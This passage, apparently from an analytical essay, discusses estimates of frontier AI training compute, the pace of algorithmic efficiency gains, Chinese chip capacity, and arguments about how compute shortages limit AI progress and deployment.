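In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov had to revise an estimate that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which Nesov had based on the expected cost of serving the models. After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov guessed that the chips served users less efficiently than assumed, that Anthropic had trained in 16-bit numbers rather than 8-bit, and that it had used half as many tokens per parameter. Together these changes cut the estimated training cluster from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. None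 of the three quantities is public, so the new estimate could be wrong in the same way.

Estimates for Chinese models have similar gaps. Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, hasn't disclosed how much text it used to train Kimi K3. Cunningham assumed Meituan's figure of 35 trillion tokens and estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, but the estimate would double if Moonshot used twice as much text.

Training after pretraining makes it even harder to estimate a model's compute from its quality. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The article attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results.

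Kaplan's disclosure could also change the sixfold estimate, which depends on figures for training compute. If outsiders overestimated training compute by a larger factor for new models than for old ones, companies reached today's capabilities with less compute than estimated, and efficiency has improved faster than sixfold a year. The rate stays the same if the factor was equal for all models.

Some judgments about China may need revising too. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, calculated that the Ascend chips Huawei hoped to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year. They thought the chips were probably still not enough to create leading models, because they were spread over many developers, ran at low utilization and often had to serve users. These are real obstacles, but 10²⁸ is a hundred times the ceiling Kaplan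 gave for most Claude models. At 30% utilization, one company would need about 3% of those chips for a year to reach that ceiling.

In May, while arguing for tighter export controls, Anthropic wrote that most gains in capability had historically come from using more compute. In December, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years. Both can be true if algorithms have become more important relative to compute, but the later statement suggests that the number of chips in a training run matters less than the earlier one implied.

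### What the other chips are for

Anthropic's spending shows that a small training run doesn't mean a small need for chips. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). At DeepSeek's $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of Anthropic's spending that quarter. Even if developing a model took five times as much compute as the final run, it would cost only 7% of the quarter's spending. Most of the rest must go to other research and to serving customers.

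Experiments are how companies find better methods, so a shortage of chips also slows algorithmic progress. Anthropic argues that such progress multiplies compute and cannot replace it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labor and C is the compute available for experiments. With equal labor and an eighth of the compute, a company would progress at 39% of the speed. If its better-equipped rival improved sixfold a year, it would improve only about twofold. The exponents are one researcher's assumption, and borrowed ideas can make up much of the loss. But a company can borrow only what others have already found, so this is a way to stay a few months behind more than a way to take the lead.

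Heim made the broader version of this argument in a 2025 RAND publication, which compares AI chips to factory equipment. A country with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or sell them widely. Heim's main evidence is that the United States had 77% of the world's AI computing power and China had 12%. With less computing power, China can support fewer leading laboratories, train fewer models at once and serve fewer users. Heim describes AI systems as virtual employees and expects the United States to be able to field about ten times as many as China.

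The tenfold figure is too high for Heim's own data, since 77 ÷ 12 is about 6.4. Heim assumes that each unit of computing power supports the same number of virtual employees in both countries. Chinese companies could narrow the gap with models that need less computation per answer, such as K3, which uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. But this would narrow the gap only while American companies lack an equally efficient design.
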